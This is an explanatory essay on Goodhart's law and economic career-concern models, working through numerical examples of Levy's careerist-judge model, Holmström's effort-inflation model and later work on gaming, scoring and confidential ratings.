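# How decision-makers distort the behaviour they are judged on: Goodhart's law and career-concern models

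## Background: measures, agents and evaluators who draw inferences

Career-concern models are economic models of people who know that someone is assessing their ability from their work, and who expect later pay or promotion to depend on that assessment. One example is a judge who hopes to be promoted to a higher court. The committee that will decide on her promotion can read her rulings and easily see whether they follow what other courts decided in similar cases, but it is much harder for the committee to see whether they are right. If its members are not lawyers, they may find out only when the losing side appeals and a higher court affirms or reverses her ruling.

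Levy (2005), in *Careerist judges and the appeals process*, gives two reasons why a judge might care what such a committee thinks. She may want prestige, much as academics do. She may also want promotion, because although a judge with life tenure need not fear dismissal, a higher court offers more pay and more influence over other judges. Levy cites Salzberger and Fenn, who found that perceived quality was a notable factor in which English appeal judges were promoted to the House of Lords.

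Suppose the judge thinks the earlier courts got it wrong, but isn't sure. If she cared only about the right outcome, she would weigh her own reading of the case against theirs. But she also wants to be promoted, so she has to consider how each ruling will look. Economists call this motive career concerns. The distortion is the gap between what she does and what someone who cared only about the right outcome would do with the same information. The evaluator is whoever forms a belief about her from what they can observe (here the committee, elsewhere an employer or a customer). Economists use career-concern models to work out which way the distortion goes and how large it is, and the answer depends heavily on what the evaluator observes.

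### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is well known in the form "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart came to the idea through monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country chose the definition of the money stock that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed worst for the quantities that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line". The wording about measures and targets came later; *The Strong, Weak and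 Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it to Keith Hoskin and credits Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

Goodhart's own explanation is about incentives. People whose behaviour a target is supposed to control usually gain by adjusting that behaviour to meet it. He adds that the authorities like to show that they have hit the targets they set, so they may let manipulation pass.

Since then, the name has also been applied to failures in which nobody reacts to being measured. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a proxy, an observable quantity used in place of the quality someone cares about, can fail to match that quality. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals true quality plus random error, so choosing the highest scorers selects for luck as well as quality, and the winners turn out worse than their scores. *Embedded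 Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a range where the old relationship between proxy and quality no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds above those it was designed for. In causal Goodhart, the person relying on the measure spoils it by acting on it. For example, building enough windmills in one place changes the wind speeds that made the site attractive. Adversarial Goodhart requires somebody else with their own goals. The standard example is a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

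Like the cobra breeders, the judge responds strategically to how she is assessed, though she need not bear the committee any ill will. Strategy and noise call for different remedies. *Embedded Agency* rates regressional Goodhart, the variant caused by noise, as the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes!"). If a committee knows that half the variation in a score is luck, it can move every score halfway back towards the average and be right on average. This correction does not affect the luck, but people change their behaviour when the committee changes how it reads a score, and that changes what the score reflects.

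Writers on AI safety mostly consider a different situation, in which an optimiser pursues a flawed objective intensively. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the result depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal under their weak Goodhart's law and harmful under their strong one, and long-tailed gaps favour the harmful outcome. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply results of this kind to general-purpose AI and argue for a limit on how far developers optimise it. In this setting, the objective is a function of what the system does, and there is no evaluator like the promotion committee to grow suspicious of a high score.

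### Why a suspicious evaluator is not enough

Under a fixed metric, such as the bounty on cobras, a given performance earns a set reward regardless of why the count is high. The evaluator in a career-concern model considers the reason. He knows what the judge stands to gain, works out how a judge in her position would behave, and interprets the ruling accordingly. This may not cure the problem, even if everyone exaggerates by ten per cent and the evaluator takes off ten per cent.

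The discount sometimes restores accuracy. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, study a statistician who estimates a scoring formula on honest data and then publishes it for use on people who can inflate their figures at a cost. In a version with a single figure, each extra point adds 0.5 to the score, and inflating the figure by an amount *a* costs *a*²/2. Everyone inflates by 0.5, because any further inflation would cost more than it added to the score, and every score comes out 0.25 too high. A statistician who knows the costs can lower all scores by 0.25, which makes the predictions as good as they were on honest data.

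Yet people keep inflating, even though it fools nobody. Anyone who stopped would save 0.125 in costs but lose 0.25 in score, because the formula now allows for inflation that this person has not done. The same thing happens in Bengt Holmström's classic model, where workers exert themselves to look able.

Hennessy and Goodhart's correction relies on everyone facing the same known costs. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, drop that assumption. In their model, the evaluator sees the sum of a person's natural level and any gaming. Gaming increases with the weight the evaluator puts on the data and with the person's skill at gaming, which varies between people. A high figure may come from a good candidate or a skilled gamer, and the evaluator cannot tell them apart by applying the same discount to everyone.

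Their illustration starts with an evaluator who has not thought about gaming. In data from people with no reason to game, each extra point on the measure goes with one extra point of quality, so he gives the measure a weight of 1. People then game it, and the data become less informative. He estimates again, finds that a smaller weight fits, and people respond to that in turn. The process can settle at a fixed point, say 0.7, where the weight he uses is the one that best fits the resulting data. His weight is then correct, but he has still lost information. If natural level and gaming ability are uncorrelated, a fixed point of 0.7 leaves 30 per cent of the variation in quality unexplained, whereas ungamed data would have left none.

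Frankel and Kartik prove that the evaluator would do better to commit in advance to a smaller weight, say 0.6. People then game less, and the data improve enough to justify a weight of about 0.75, but the evaluator must not use it. With uncorrelated traits, the remaining error falls modestly, to about 27 per cent. This gain depends on the evaluator keeping the commitment, which he will be tempted to break each time he looks at the data.

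A reasoning evaluator does not always lose information. If abler people always find it easier to push their figures up, as in Michael Spence's model of education as a signal to employers, people of different ability can end up with different figures, and the evaluator can infer ability exactly. Frankel and Kartik also assume that gaming affects nothing the evaluator wants except accuracy. A court ruling is different because it settles somebody's case as well as giving the committee evidence of the judge's ability. If a judge rules the wrong way to look able, the committee can discount the ruling as evidence about her, but that does not help the party who should have won.

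### Notation and Bayes' rule

Levy's model supplies a notation that fits most such situations.

- *w*, the true state, is the right answer in the case: *y* (for the plaintiff) or *n* (against).
- *q*, the strength of past decisions, is the probability that the answer they favour is right, before anyone has looked into the present case. By convention they favour *y*, and *q* lies between 0.5 and 1.
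- *s*, the private signal, is the answer that the judge's own study of the case suggests, again *y* or *n*.
- *t*, her ability, is the probability that her signal is right. It runs from 0.5, no better than a coin toss, to 1. She knows *t*, and the evaluator does not.
- *d* is her decision. She follows past decisions with *d* = *y* and contradicts them with *d* = *n*.

Legal questions may not have objectively right answers, so Levy treats *w* as an approximation to the ruling everyone would agree on if they all had the same information. Before the judge receives her signal, everyone shares a prior belief about *w*, measured by *q*. This belief is uncertain because earlier cases only partly resemble the present one, or because norms and conditions have changed since.

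Now let *q* = 0.8, and let the judge's signal point the other way, to *n*. Suppose her ability is 0.7. Out of 1,000 cases like this one, *y* is the right answer in 800 and *n* in 200. Her signal errs in 30 per cent of the 800, so in 240 cases she gets the signal *n* although *y* is right. It is correct in 70 per cent of the 200, which makes another 140. She therefore gets the signal *n* in 380 cases, and in 240 of them, or 63 per cent, the past decisions are right and she is wrong. She should follow them against her own reading. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result for any *t* and *q*:

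Pr(*w* = *y* | *s* = *n*) = (1 − *t*)*q* / [(1 − *t*)*q* + *t*(1 − *q*)]

| Ability *t* | Probability that past decisions are right, when *q* = 0.8 and the signal contradicts them | Better decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | follow |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | follow |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | follow |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | either |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | contradict |
| 1.0 | 0 | contradict |

The probability passes one half where (1 − *t*)*q* equals *t*(1 − *q*), that is, where *t* = *q*. A judge should follow a signal that contradicts past decisions only if *t* exceeds 0.8, so only if she is more reliable than the record. For a judge who cares only about the right answer and whose decision is final, 0.8 is the cutoff, the level of ability above which she departs from the prior. The possibility of appeal moves the cutoff somewhat. If her signal agrees with past decisions, she follows them whatever her ability.

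Levy assumes that the evaluator initially considers every ability from 0.5 to 1 equally likely, which makes the average 0.75. With *q* = 0.8, three judges in five are below the cutoff. They should always follow past decisions, and will be right 80 per cent of the time. The other two in five should follow their own signals, and will be right 90 per cent of the time on average. Overall, judges will be right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if they all followed their own signals.

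### Equilibrium

A judge's reputation is the evaluator's expected value of *t* given the available evidence. This reputation depends on how the evaluator thinks judges behave, and judges' behaviour depends on how they expect the evaluator to interpret the evidence. Economists therefore look for an equilibrium, in which each judge's behaviour is the best for her given the evaluator's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct given how judges behave.

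Suppose every judge uses the cutoff of 0.8, and the evaluator knows this but never learns who was right. Only judges above 0.8 contradict past decisions, so by Bayes' rule a judge who contradicts them has a reputation of 0.89 and one who follows them has 0.73. These beliefs are correct, but the behaviour is not a best response to them if judges care only about reputation. A judge with an ability of 0.6 would gain by contradicting past decisions, as would every other judge below the cutoff. If they did, the beliefs would be wrong. The cutoff that yields the most correct rulings is therefore not an equilibrium among such judges.

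Suppose instead that every judge follows past decisions regardless of her signal. The evaluator then learns nothing from a ruling, and every reputation stays at 0.75. This is a pooling equilibrium, one in which decisions do not depend on private information. It requires that the evaluator would think no better of a judge who departed from past decisions. Bayes' rule cannot exclude that belief, because no judge ever departs from them in this equilibrium. Levy shows that an informative equilibrium, in which decisions do depend on private information, can exist even among judges who care only about reputation, since the weaker ones fear that an appeal would expose them.

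The economist Prat, writing about experts whose employers watch them at work, distinguishes two things that career concerns can damage. Discipline is the quality of present decisions, and sorting is how well the evaluator can later tell able people from less able ones. In the example, pooling harms both. The share of correct rulings falls from 84 to 80 per cent, and the evaluator cannot tell a judge with an ability of 0.95 from one who does no better than chance. But a promotion system that encourages sound rulings today may be worse at finding the judges who will make sound rulings in ten years' time. Levy ranks systems only by their present rulings and leaves that trade-off open.

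## How judging people by output leads them to inflate output

Unlike the judge in the last example, who chooses between two rulings, a worker may be able to raise a figure by a little or a lot, and economists can calculate how far she will raise it. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) sets out the standard model. Employers learn about a worker's ability by watching her performance, and in each period they pay her what they expect her to produce. No contract ties her pay to her current output, but she still has a reason to raise it because it affects her next wage. Holmström calls this link an "implicit contract".

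### The two-period model

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, solves a version with two periods in a few lines. In the first period the worker produces

*X* = *t* + *a* + *e*

where *t* is her ability, *a* is her effort and *e* is noise, or luck. Ability is now an amount of output instead of a probability of being right. The evaluator's beliefs about *t* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance σ²(*t*). Luck is also normal, with mean zero and variance σ²(*e*). Unlike Levy's judge, the worker doesn't know her own ability. Effort costs her *a*²/2. The evaluator sees *X* but not the effort behind it (he lacks action transparency), and in the second period he pays her his expected value of *t*, which is her reputation. Nobody will judge her after that, so she makes no effort in the second period.

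Suppose the evaluator expects an effort of *a*\*. He subtracts it from her output, which leaves ability plus luck, and then applies Bayes' rule:

reputation = *b*(*X* − *a*\*) + (1 − *b*)*μ*, where *b* = σ²(*t*) / (σ²(*t*) + σ²(*e*))

The weight *b* that the evaluator puts on output, after subtracting the effort he expects, is the share of the remaining variation that comes from ability. A worker who chooses effort *a* can expect a reputation of *μ* + *b*(*a* − *a*\*), so each extra unit of effort raises her expected reputation by *b*. The disutility of that extra unit is *a*, so she stops where the two are equal, at *a* = *b*. In equilibrium the evaluator's expectation is correct, so *a*\* = *b* as well.

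If ability and luck both have a variance of 1, the weight the employer puts on output is 0.5, and the worker's effort is also 0.5. If average ability is 5 and she produces 7, he subtracts 0.5 for effort, which leaves 6.5. He then moves his estimate of her ability halfway from 5 to 6.5 and pays her 5.75. If the variance of luck falls to 0.25, the weight and her effort both rise to 0.8.

In either case, the evaluator subtracts on average exactly what effort has added, so average pay equals average ability. Workers would therefore gain if they could all promise to stop making this effort, since they would earn the same on average and avoid its cost. But they would not keep the promise. When the weight is 0.8, a worker who stops avoids an effort cost of 0.32 but loses 0.64 in pay, because the evaluator still subtracts 0.8. If he believed her promise and subtracted nothing, she could gain 0.64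 in pay by breaking it, again at an effort cost of 0.32.

The same problem arises in Hennessy and Goodhart's example of the published scoring formula. In Holmström's model, though, the weight on output comes from what the evaluator does not yet know about the worker, rather than from a published formula. His information therefore determines how much she inflates her output.

### When the effort is wasted and when it is useful

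In the first case, effort only inflates the measure. Someone who cared only about the right outcome would make no effort, so the distortion is all of *b*. Each worker wastes 0.125 when the weight is 0.5 and 0.32 when it is 0.8. The evaluator can still sort workers by ability, because they all inflate their output by the same amount and he can subtract it. After he sees a worker's output, the remaining variance in his beliefs about her ability is 0.5 when the weight is 0.5 and 0.2 when it is 0.8, the same as if nobody inflated their output. A more precise measure therefore sorts workers better but leads them to waste more effort.

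Now suppose each unit of effort produces real output worth one unit. Someone who cared only about the output and the burden of producing it would choose an effort of 1. A worker on a fixed wage with no future career to consider would choose zero. Career concerns raise her effort to 0.5 or 0.8, so the pressure is useful but still too weak. It is weaker still if she gives next year's pay less weight than this year's effort.

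Much work lies between these cases. Suppose a consultant spends extra hours on a report, and 30 per cent of what those hours seem to add is useful to the client. The best effort is then 0.3. At an effort of 0.5, the useful part is worth 0.15 and the hours cost 0.125, a small net gain. At 0.8, the useful part is worth 0.24 and the hours cost 0.32, a net loss. Career pressure therefore becomes harmful when a more precise measure raises effort from 0.5 to 0.8. Holmström concludes more generally that career motives can help or harm, depending on how well the worker's interest in her reputation matches the firm's interest in profit.

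### Information that raises the pressure and information that lowers it

In the formula for *b*, a smaller variance of luck raises effort and a smaller variance of ability lowers it, so more information can have either effect. An exercise by Liang shows both, starting from variances of 1 and an effort of 0.5. If the firm collects separate data on the worker's ability, with an error variance of 1, it relies less on her output, and the weight and her effort fall to one third. If the firm instead collects equally noisy data on her luck, such as whether she had a bad day or had help, it can allow for luck when judging her output. Her output then becomes a better guide to her ability, and her effort rises to two thirds.

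A long record has the same effect as data on ability. If an evaluator's beliefs about a worker's ability start with a variance of 1, and each output has a noise variance of 1, seeing nine outputs reduces the variance of his beliefs to 0.1. He then gives her tenth output a weight of about 0.09, so she has little reason to inflate it and little career reason to work hard.

Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, derived a condition that covers many more kinds of evidence. They calculate how strongly each result the evaluator might see points to slightly more effort, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. The reward for a little more effort equals the covariance between this ratio and ability, so the pressure is strong when the results that effort makes more likely are also the results that able people tend to get. With normal distributions,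 the covariance equals Holmström's weight.

They also show that coarser information can increase effort. In their example, employers learn only whether a student passed an exam. The result matters most to a student whose grade is likely to be near the pass mark. With explicit bonuses, by contrast, a noisier version of the same evidence never makes it cheaper to motivate someone.

Suppose eight students in ten are ordinary, with an ability of 50, one in ten is outstanding, at 80, and one in ten is weak, at 20. No student knows which kind she is. Luck moves a mark by up to five points either way, with every amount equally likely. If employers see the marks, they subtract the effort they expect, and any result from 45 to 55 then identifies an ordinary student, so one more mark does almost nothing for her reputation. Now suppose the school reports only a pass or a fail, and half of the ordinary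 students pass. The average ability is 56 among all those who pass and 44 among all those who fail. An extra mark raises an ordinary student's chance of passing by ten percentage points, which adds 1.2 points to her reputation on average. The students work harder than when employers saw the marks, but employers can no longer pick out the outstanding ones.

All this assumes that effort adds the same amount to everyone's output. Gan and Li (2026), in *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns*, study work in which effort changes how much the result reveals about ability. Suppose that half of all workers are able and that without effort any project succeeds 20 per cent of the time. With effort, able workers succeed 80 per cent of the time and the rest 40 per cent. If employers expect effort, a success raises the probability that a worker is able to 67 per cent and a failure lowers it to 25 per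 cent, so she has a career reason to try. If they expect no effort, a success does not change their estimate of her ability, so she has no career reason to try. Either expectation can be correct in equilibrium. Holmström's model has only one equilibrium, because the weight employers put on output does not depend on how much effort they expect.

### When some people are better at gaming than others

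The evaluator in Holmström's model can subtract inflation because he knows how much there is. If people differ privately in how easily they can inflate the measure, he can subtract only the average. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that higher stakes then make the measure more informative about people's ability to game it and less informative about what they would have done without the incentive to inflate it.

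A simple case without luck shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the figure is *X* = *t* + *mbg*, where *t* is a person's ability, *g* is their skill at gaming, *b* is again the weight that the evaluator puts on the figure, and *m* measures the stakes. Ability and gaming skill each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. The weight that best fits the data is then 1/(1 + *m*²*b*²), and at the fixed point this equals *b*.

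| Stakes *m* | Weight *b* at the fixed point | Variation in ability that the figure explains | Variation in gaming skill that it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 68% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 20% | 80% |

In Holmström's model, raising the stakes would waste more effort but leave the evaluator's accuracy unchanged. Here it also makes him less accurate. Frankel and Kartik point out that one evaluator can harm another in this way. Suppose one lender relies on a credit score, and a second lender with as much to offer borrowers starts using it too. The stakes double, and the share of the variation in ability that the first lender cannot explain rises from 32 to 50 per cent, although he has changed nothing.

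Sometimes an evaluator wants to know about gaming skill, since a student who is good at preparing for tests may also be good at preparing for later courses. Frankel and Kartik consider an evaluator who wants to estimate a mixture of the two traits. With *m* = 1 and uncorrelated traits, stronger incentives start to help the evaluator once gaming skill makes up more than about 38 per cent of the mixture.

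### Committing to rely less on the measure

An evaluator who cares only about ability does better to commit to a weight below the fixed point, as the earlier example of 0.7 and 0.6 showed. His error has two parts. The first comes from the information that gaming has destroyed, and the second from failing to make the best use of the information that remains. At the fixed point the second part is zero. In the case with *m* = 1, lowering the weight by 0.01 from the fixed point reduces the first part by about 0.64 per cent of the variation in ability. It raises the second by only about 0.04 per cent, because small departures from the best use of data add very little error. Further reductions add more, and the best weight is 0.59, where his total error is 29 per cent, down from 32 at the fixed point.

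For uncorrelated traits, Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always more than about 79 per cent of the fixed-point weight, however easy the measure is to game. The advice is therefore to trim the weight but never to ignore the measure. The improvement from trimming is modest when the traits are uncorrelated, but it can be very large when the best candidates tend to be the worst at gaming.

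The evaluator will be tempted to raise the weight again once he sees the better data, and competition makes his commitment to a lower weight even harder to keep. A small bank that underweights credit scores misprices its own loans and gets almost no benefit, because borrowers go on gaming the scores for all the other banks. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competitive markets to settle at the fixed point, and they suggest that more competition between colleges could make admissions less accurate.

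One way around this problem is to let someone else hold the data. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2019) studies an intermediary, such as a credit-scoring company, that combines several figures about a person into a single score. The lender sees only the score and uses it as well as he can. This works only if the score combines several figures, because a lender who knew that the company had halved a single figure would simply double it. When there are several, he cannot tell which of them produced a high score, so he cannot undo the company's weights.

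Suppose a borrower's quality is the sum of two independent traits, each with a variance of 1. One measure is her use of her credit limit, which she can game, with *m* = 1 as before. The other trait is measured by the length of her credit history, which she cannot change. The best weights on the two measures depend on what the lender can commit to.

| Arrangement | Weight on the figure she can game | Weight on the figure she cannot | Remaining error |
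|---|---|---|---|
| Lender sees both figures | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.318 |
| Lender sees only a score | 0.62 | 1.08 | 0.299 |
| Lender binds himself to a formula | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.289 |

To discourage gaming, the score gives the first figure a weight of 0.62, less than the 0.72 the lender would choose if he could see both figures. It has to give the second figure more weight than he would, 1.08 instead of 1, because he will take the score at face value only if it is right on average. Hiding the figures from him achieves about two thirds of the improvement that full commitment would bring. Ball proves that, for linear rules in general, an evaluator who can commit to his decisions loses the least information, one who sees only a score loses at least as much, and one who sees all the data but cannot commit may lose the most.

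Some experimental evidence supports designing rules with gaming in mind. Ball cites a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues, who estimated how easily people could manipulate their data and built a decision rule that accounted for this. It outperformed a rule trained as if nobody would change their behaviour in response.

### Rating several people at once

In these models, the designer wants to discourage gaming. But an employer who benefits from effort wants career concerns to be strong, and can also influence them by deciding what to reveal. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) extends Holmström's model to several workers whose abilities are correlated, perhaps because they went through the same selection process or training. Their employer commits in advance to a rating system, and outside employers set each worker's pay based on the ratings they see.

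When workers' abilities are correlated, a colleague's strong performance raises a worker's reputation because it suggests that the whole group is able. But it also gives outsiders separate evidence of her ability, so they rely less on her own output, which weakens her incentive to work. Yildirim calls this reputational free-riding. For example, if ability and luck each have a variance of 1, a worker's effort is 0.5 when outsiders see only her own output. When they see the outputs of both workers in a pair, her effort falls to 0.47 if the two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.37 if the correlation is 0.9.

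The employer can avoid it with confidential ratings, meaning that the outsiders who might hire a worker see her rating and nobody else's. When distributions are normal and luck is independent across workers, the form of the best rating depends on how much a worker's own output reveals:

- If ability varies more than luck, the best rating marks her down when her colleagues do well.
- If luck varies more than ability, the best rating gives her some credit for their success. Her own output is then a poor guide to her ability, and including theirs makes the rating a better one, so outsiders give it more weight.
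- If the two vary equally, the employer should report her own output and leave her colleagues out.

For example, if luck has a variance of 4 and the correlation is 0.9, effort is 0.17 when outsiders see everything, 0.20 when they see only a worker's own output, and 0.21 under the best confidential rating.

Public ratings give the employer less control, because outsiders can combine them. If each rating reports one worker's output, publishing the ratings reveals every worker's output to everyone. Yildirim proves that the best public system never produces more effort from any worker than the best confidential one. Average pay is the same under both, since outsiders set pay equal to expected ability and their estimates are right on average. The employer therefore prefers confidential ratings, while the workers prefer public ones because they get the same average pay for no more effort. The employer's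 preference depends on effort being productive, because if effort only inflates output, the system that produces the most effort also wastes the most.

Yildirim's evidence is mostly indirect. MacLeod and colleagues found in 2017 that Colombian employers rewarded graduates for their college's reputation. When a new exit exam gave employers a signal of each graduate's skill, the reward for reputation fell and the reward for individual scores rose. This supports the assumption that employers judge people partly by their peers when individual evidence is poor, though it does not test how anyone's effort responded. About 60 per cent of private-sector workers in the United States also report that their employer bans or discourages talk about pay, as the model would predict if pay reveals a worker's rating. But employers may want secrecy for other reasons, such as a stronger position in wage bargaining.

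## Judges assessed on whether they follow earlier decisions

Holmström's evaluator can adjust a worker's output for the effort he expects, but a judge's ruling allows no such adjustment. The evaluator in Levy's model instead infers a judge's ability from whether she contradicts earlier decisions. A judge with poor information of her own has little reason to contradict them, so contradiction looks like a mark of ability, and judges who want promotion do it too often. Fear of reversal by a higher court limits this distortion but does not remove it.

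### The model step by step

As before, earlier decisions favour *y* and are right with probability *q*, but they do not bind the judge. Her ability *t* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

1. The judge studies the case, receives her signal and rules.
2. The losing party decides whether to appeal. Winning is worth 1 to him and losing 0. An appeal costs each side an amount that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the parties learn this amount only after the ruling. The loser appeals if he thinks the chance of success exceeds the cost.
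3. If he appeals, the higher court discovers the right answer. It upholds the ruling if the judge was right and reverses it if she was wrong.
4. The evaluator forms a belief about the judge's ability from her ruling and from the result of the appeal, if there was one. Without an appeal he never learns who was right.

Under these assumptions about cost, the chance of an appeal equals the loser's estimate of the chance that the ruling is wrong. If 30 per cent of rulings of a given kind are wrong, 30 per cent of them go to appeal.

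The judge wants only to maximise her expected reputation and gains nothing from a correct ruling in itself. Several of the other assumptions just simplify the algebra, and Levy argues that the results still hold if the higher court sometimes errs or if the parties know something about the merits of the case. In *Careerist Judges*, an earlier version of the paper, Levy (2003) singles out as important the assumption that the judge knows something about her own ability that the evaluator is trying to find out.

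### What a judge who cared about the outcome would do

Without appeals, the efficient cutoff, the one that such a judge would use, is *q*. Appeals change it in two ways.

When a judge's ability exactly equals *q* and her signal opposes the record, either ruling is equally likely to be right. But losers appeal more often when the judge contradicts the record, because they know it favours them. The higher court is therefore more likely to correct a mistaken contradiction than a mistaken decision to follow. If appeals cost society nothing, she should contradict the record, and so should some slightly less able judges. With *q* = 0.8, the efficient ability cutoff for contradicting falls to 0.74.

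But appeals are costly, and contradictions provoke more of them. Levy uses *θ* for the weight society puts on these costs relative to getting the right answer. As *θ* grows, the efficient cutoff rises, and with *q* = 0.8 it approaches 0.90, where losers would appeal both kinds of ruling equally often.

### The evaluator's four reputations

Suppose the evaluator believes that every judge contradicts the record only if her signal opposes it and her ability exceeds a cutoff *k*. If he also knew whether a judge's decision was right, he could place her in one of four groups (followed or contradicted the record, rightly or wrongly) and work out the average ability in each.

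Only judges with ability above *k* contradict the record. A judge of ability *t* gets the right signal with probability *t*, so the evaluator weights each ability by *t* among judges who contradict the record and are right, and by 1 − *t* among those who contradict it and are wrong. Judges below *k* follow the record whatever their signal, so they get a weight of 1 whether the record is right or wrong. Judges above *k* follow it only when their signal agrees with it, so they get a weight of *t* if the record is right and 1 − *t* if it is wrong.

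| Ruling and outcome | Reputation when the cutoff is *k* | Value at *k* = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted, right | 2(1 + *k* + *k*²) / [3(1 + *k*)] | 0.80 |
| Followed, right | (5 + 12*k*² − 8*k*³) / [12*k*(2 − *k*)] | 0.76 |
| Contradicted, wrong | (1 + 2*k*) / 3 | 0.71 |
| Followed, wrong | (1 + 8*k*³) / (12*k*²) | 0.64 |

The last column uses 0.57 because that is the equilibrium cutoff when *q* = 0.8. For either ruling, a judge who was right has a better reputation than one who was wrong, because able judges are right more often. This is why judges in Levy's model, who want to look able, dislike reversal. Earlier writers had assumed the dislike. Whether or not the judge was right, contradicting earlier decisions earns a better reputation than following them, because the followers include all the judges below the cutoff.

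### Why weaker judges hold back

Even if contradiction always looks better, the prospect of an appeal deters weaker judges from it. With *q* = 0.8, losers appeal 52 per cent of contradictions but only 9 per cent of the rulings that follow the record. A judge who contradicts will probably have her ruling tested, and she knows better than anyone else how the test is likely to go.

Suppose two judges receive a signal against the record. The first has an ability of 0.9 and a 69 per cent chance of being right if she contradicts the record. She can expect a reputation of 0.77 from contradicting and 0.74 from following. The second has an ability of 0.5, so her signal is worthless and her chance of being right if she contradicts is 20 per cent. She can expect a reputation of 0.744 from contradicting and 0.746 from following, so she narrowly prefers to follow.

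The cutoff is the ability at which the two expected reputations are equal. If the evaluator expected a cutoff of 0.5, with every judge following her own signal, he would learn nothing about a judge's ability from contradiction by itself. A judge would have a reputation of 0.78 if she was right and 0.67 if she was wrong, whichever way she ruled, so the weakest judges would do better to rely on the record. If he instead expected a cutoff of 0.7, he would think so highly of judges who contradicted that even one who did so wrongly would have a reputation of 0.80, against 0.75 for one who followed and was right. Every judge would then contradict. As the expected cutoff rises between these two values, contradicting becomes steadily more attractive relative to following. Levy proves that the two balance at exactly one point, so there is only one informative equilibrium.

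### Why the cutoff never exceeds 0.625

A stronger record makes following more attractive, so the cutoff rises with *q*, but far more slowly than it should. The efficient cutoffs in this table are the lowest possible because they assume that appeals cost society nothing.

| Strength of past decisions *q* | Efficient cutoff | Cutoff of a judge who wants only reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
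| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

As *q* approaches 1, the efficient cutoff also approaches 1, but the other cutoff stops at 0.625. When the record is almost certainly right, a judge at the cutoff is choosing between following and being right or contradicting and being wrong. When the record is right, every judge falls into one of these two groups. Able judges are no more likely than others to be assigned such cases, so the average ability across the two groups is still 0.75. The groups can therefore have equal reputations only if each has a reputation of 0.75. Judges who contradict and are wrong have an average ability of (1 + 2*k*)/3, which equals 0.75 when *k* = 0.625.

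If the evaluator expected a cutoff above 0.625, a judge would look better for departing from earlier decisions and being wrong than for following them and being right, so no judge would follow them. This bound depends on all abilities from 0.5 to 1 being equally likely, and Levy notes that another distribution would give a different bound.

In 10,000 cases, a record that is right 99 per cent of the time is wrong in 100. Judges who want only reputation contradict it in about 1,470 cases and are right in about 60 of them. Judges who cared about the outcome would contradict it in fewer than ten. A reputation-seeking judge with an ability of 0.9 who contradicts such a record knows that she has only an 8 per cent chance of being right. As the record approaches certainty, three judges in four are still above the cutoff, and together they contradict it in 14 per cent of cases.

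The higher court would undo most of this damage. Losers know how strong the record is, and when *q* = 0.99 they appeal 96 per cent of contradictions. The main harm is therefore the many appeals that should not have been needed.

### How far Levy proves that judges contradict too much

Levy's main result (Proposition 3) is that judges who want only reputation contradict the record too often if *θ* is high enough, whatever the strength of the record, or if the record is strong enough, whatever the value of *θ*. She could not prove this for weak records when appeals are cheap, because the efficient cutoff is too complicated to handle algebraically, but her numerical calculations gave the same answer. The table agrees with her result, since the careerist judge's cutoff is lower in every row.

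The condition on *θ* also affects how much the distortion matters. With *q* = 0.8, careerist judges get 79 per cent of their rulings right, slightly less than the 80 per cent they would get right by always following the record. After appeals, though, 87 per cent of cases end correctly, almost exactly the same share as with judges who use the efficient cutoff of 0.74. Blind following would leave only 84 per cent correct after appeals, because it gives losers no hint of which rulings to challenge. Careerist judges do add to the cost of appeals, because 21 per cent of cases are appealed instead of 16 per cent. Levy argues that if appeals were cheap, the legal system would send almost every case to the higher court, and the fact that it doesn't suggests that they are expensive.

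Real judges presumably care about being right as well as being promoted. A judge with both motives uses a cutoff between the efficient one and the careerist one.

### Judges who want to be right and follow each other into error

Courts without career concerns can have the opposite problem and follow other courts too readily. In *Stampede to Judgment*, Daughety and Reinganum (1999) modelled appeals courts that try to match the supreme court's view of the law. Each court has some private information about that view and sees what other appeals courts have decided. As decisions accumulate, later courts rely more on them and less on their own information, a pattern known as herding. In the paper's example, six United States circuit courts had found a basic provision of a law constitutional before the Supreme Court struck it down.

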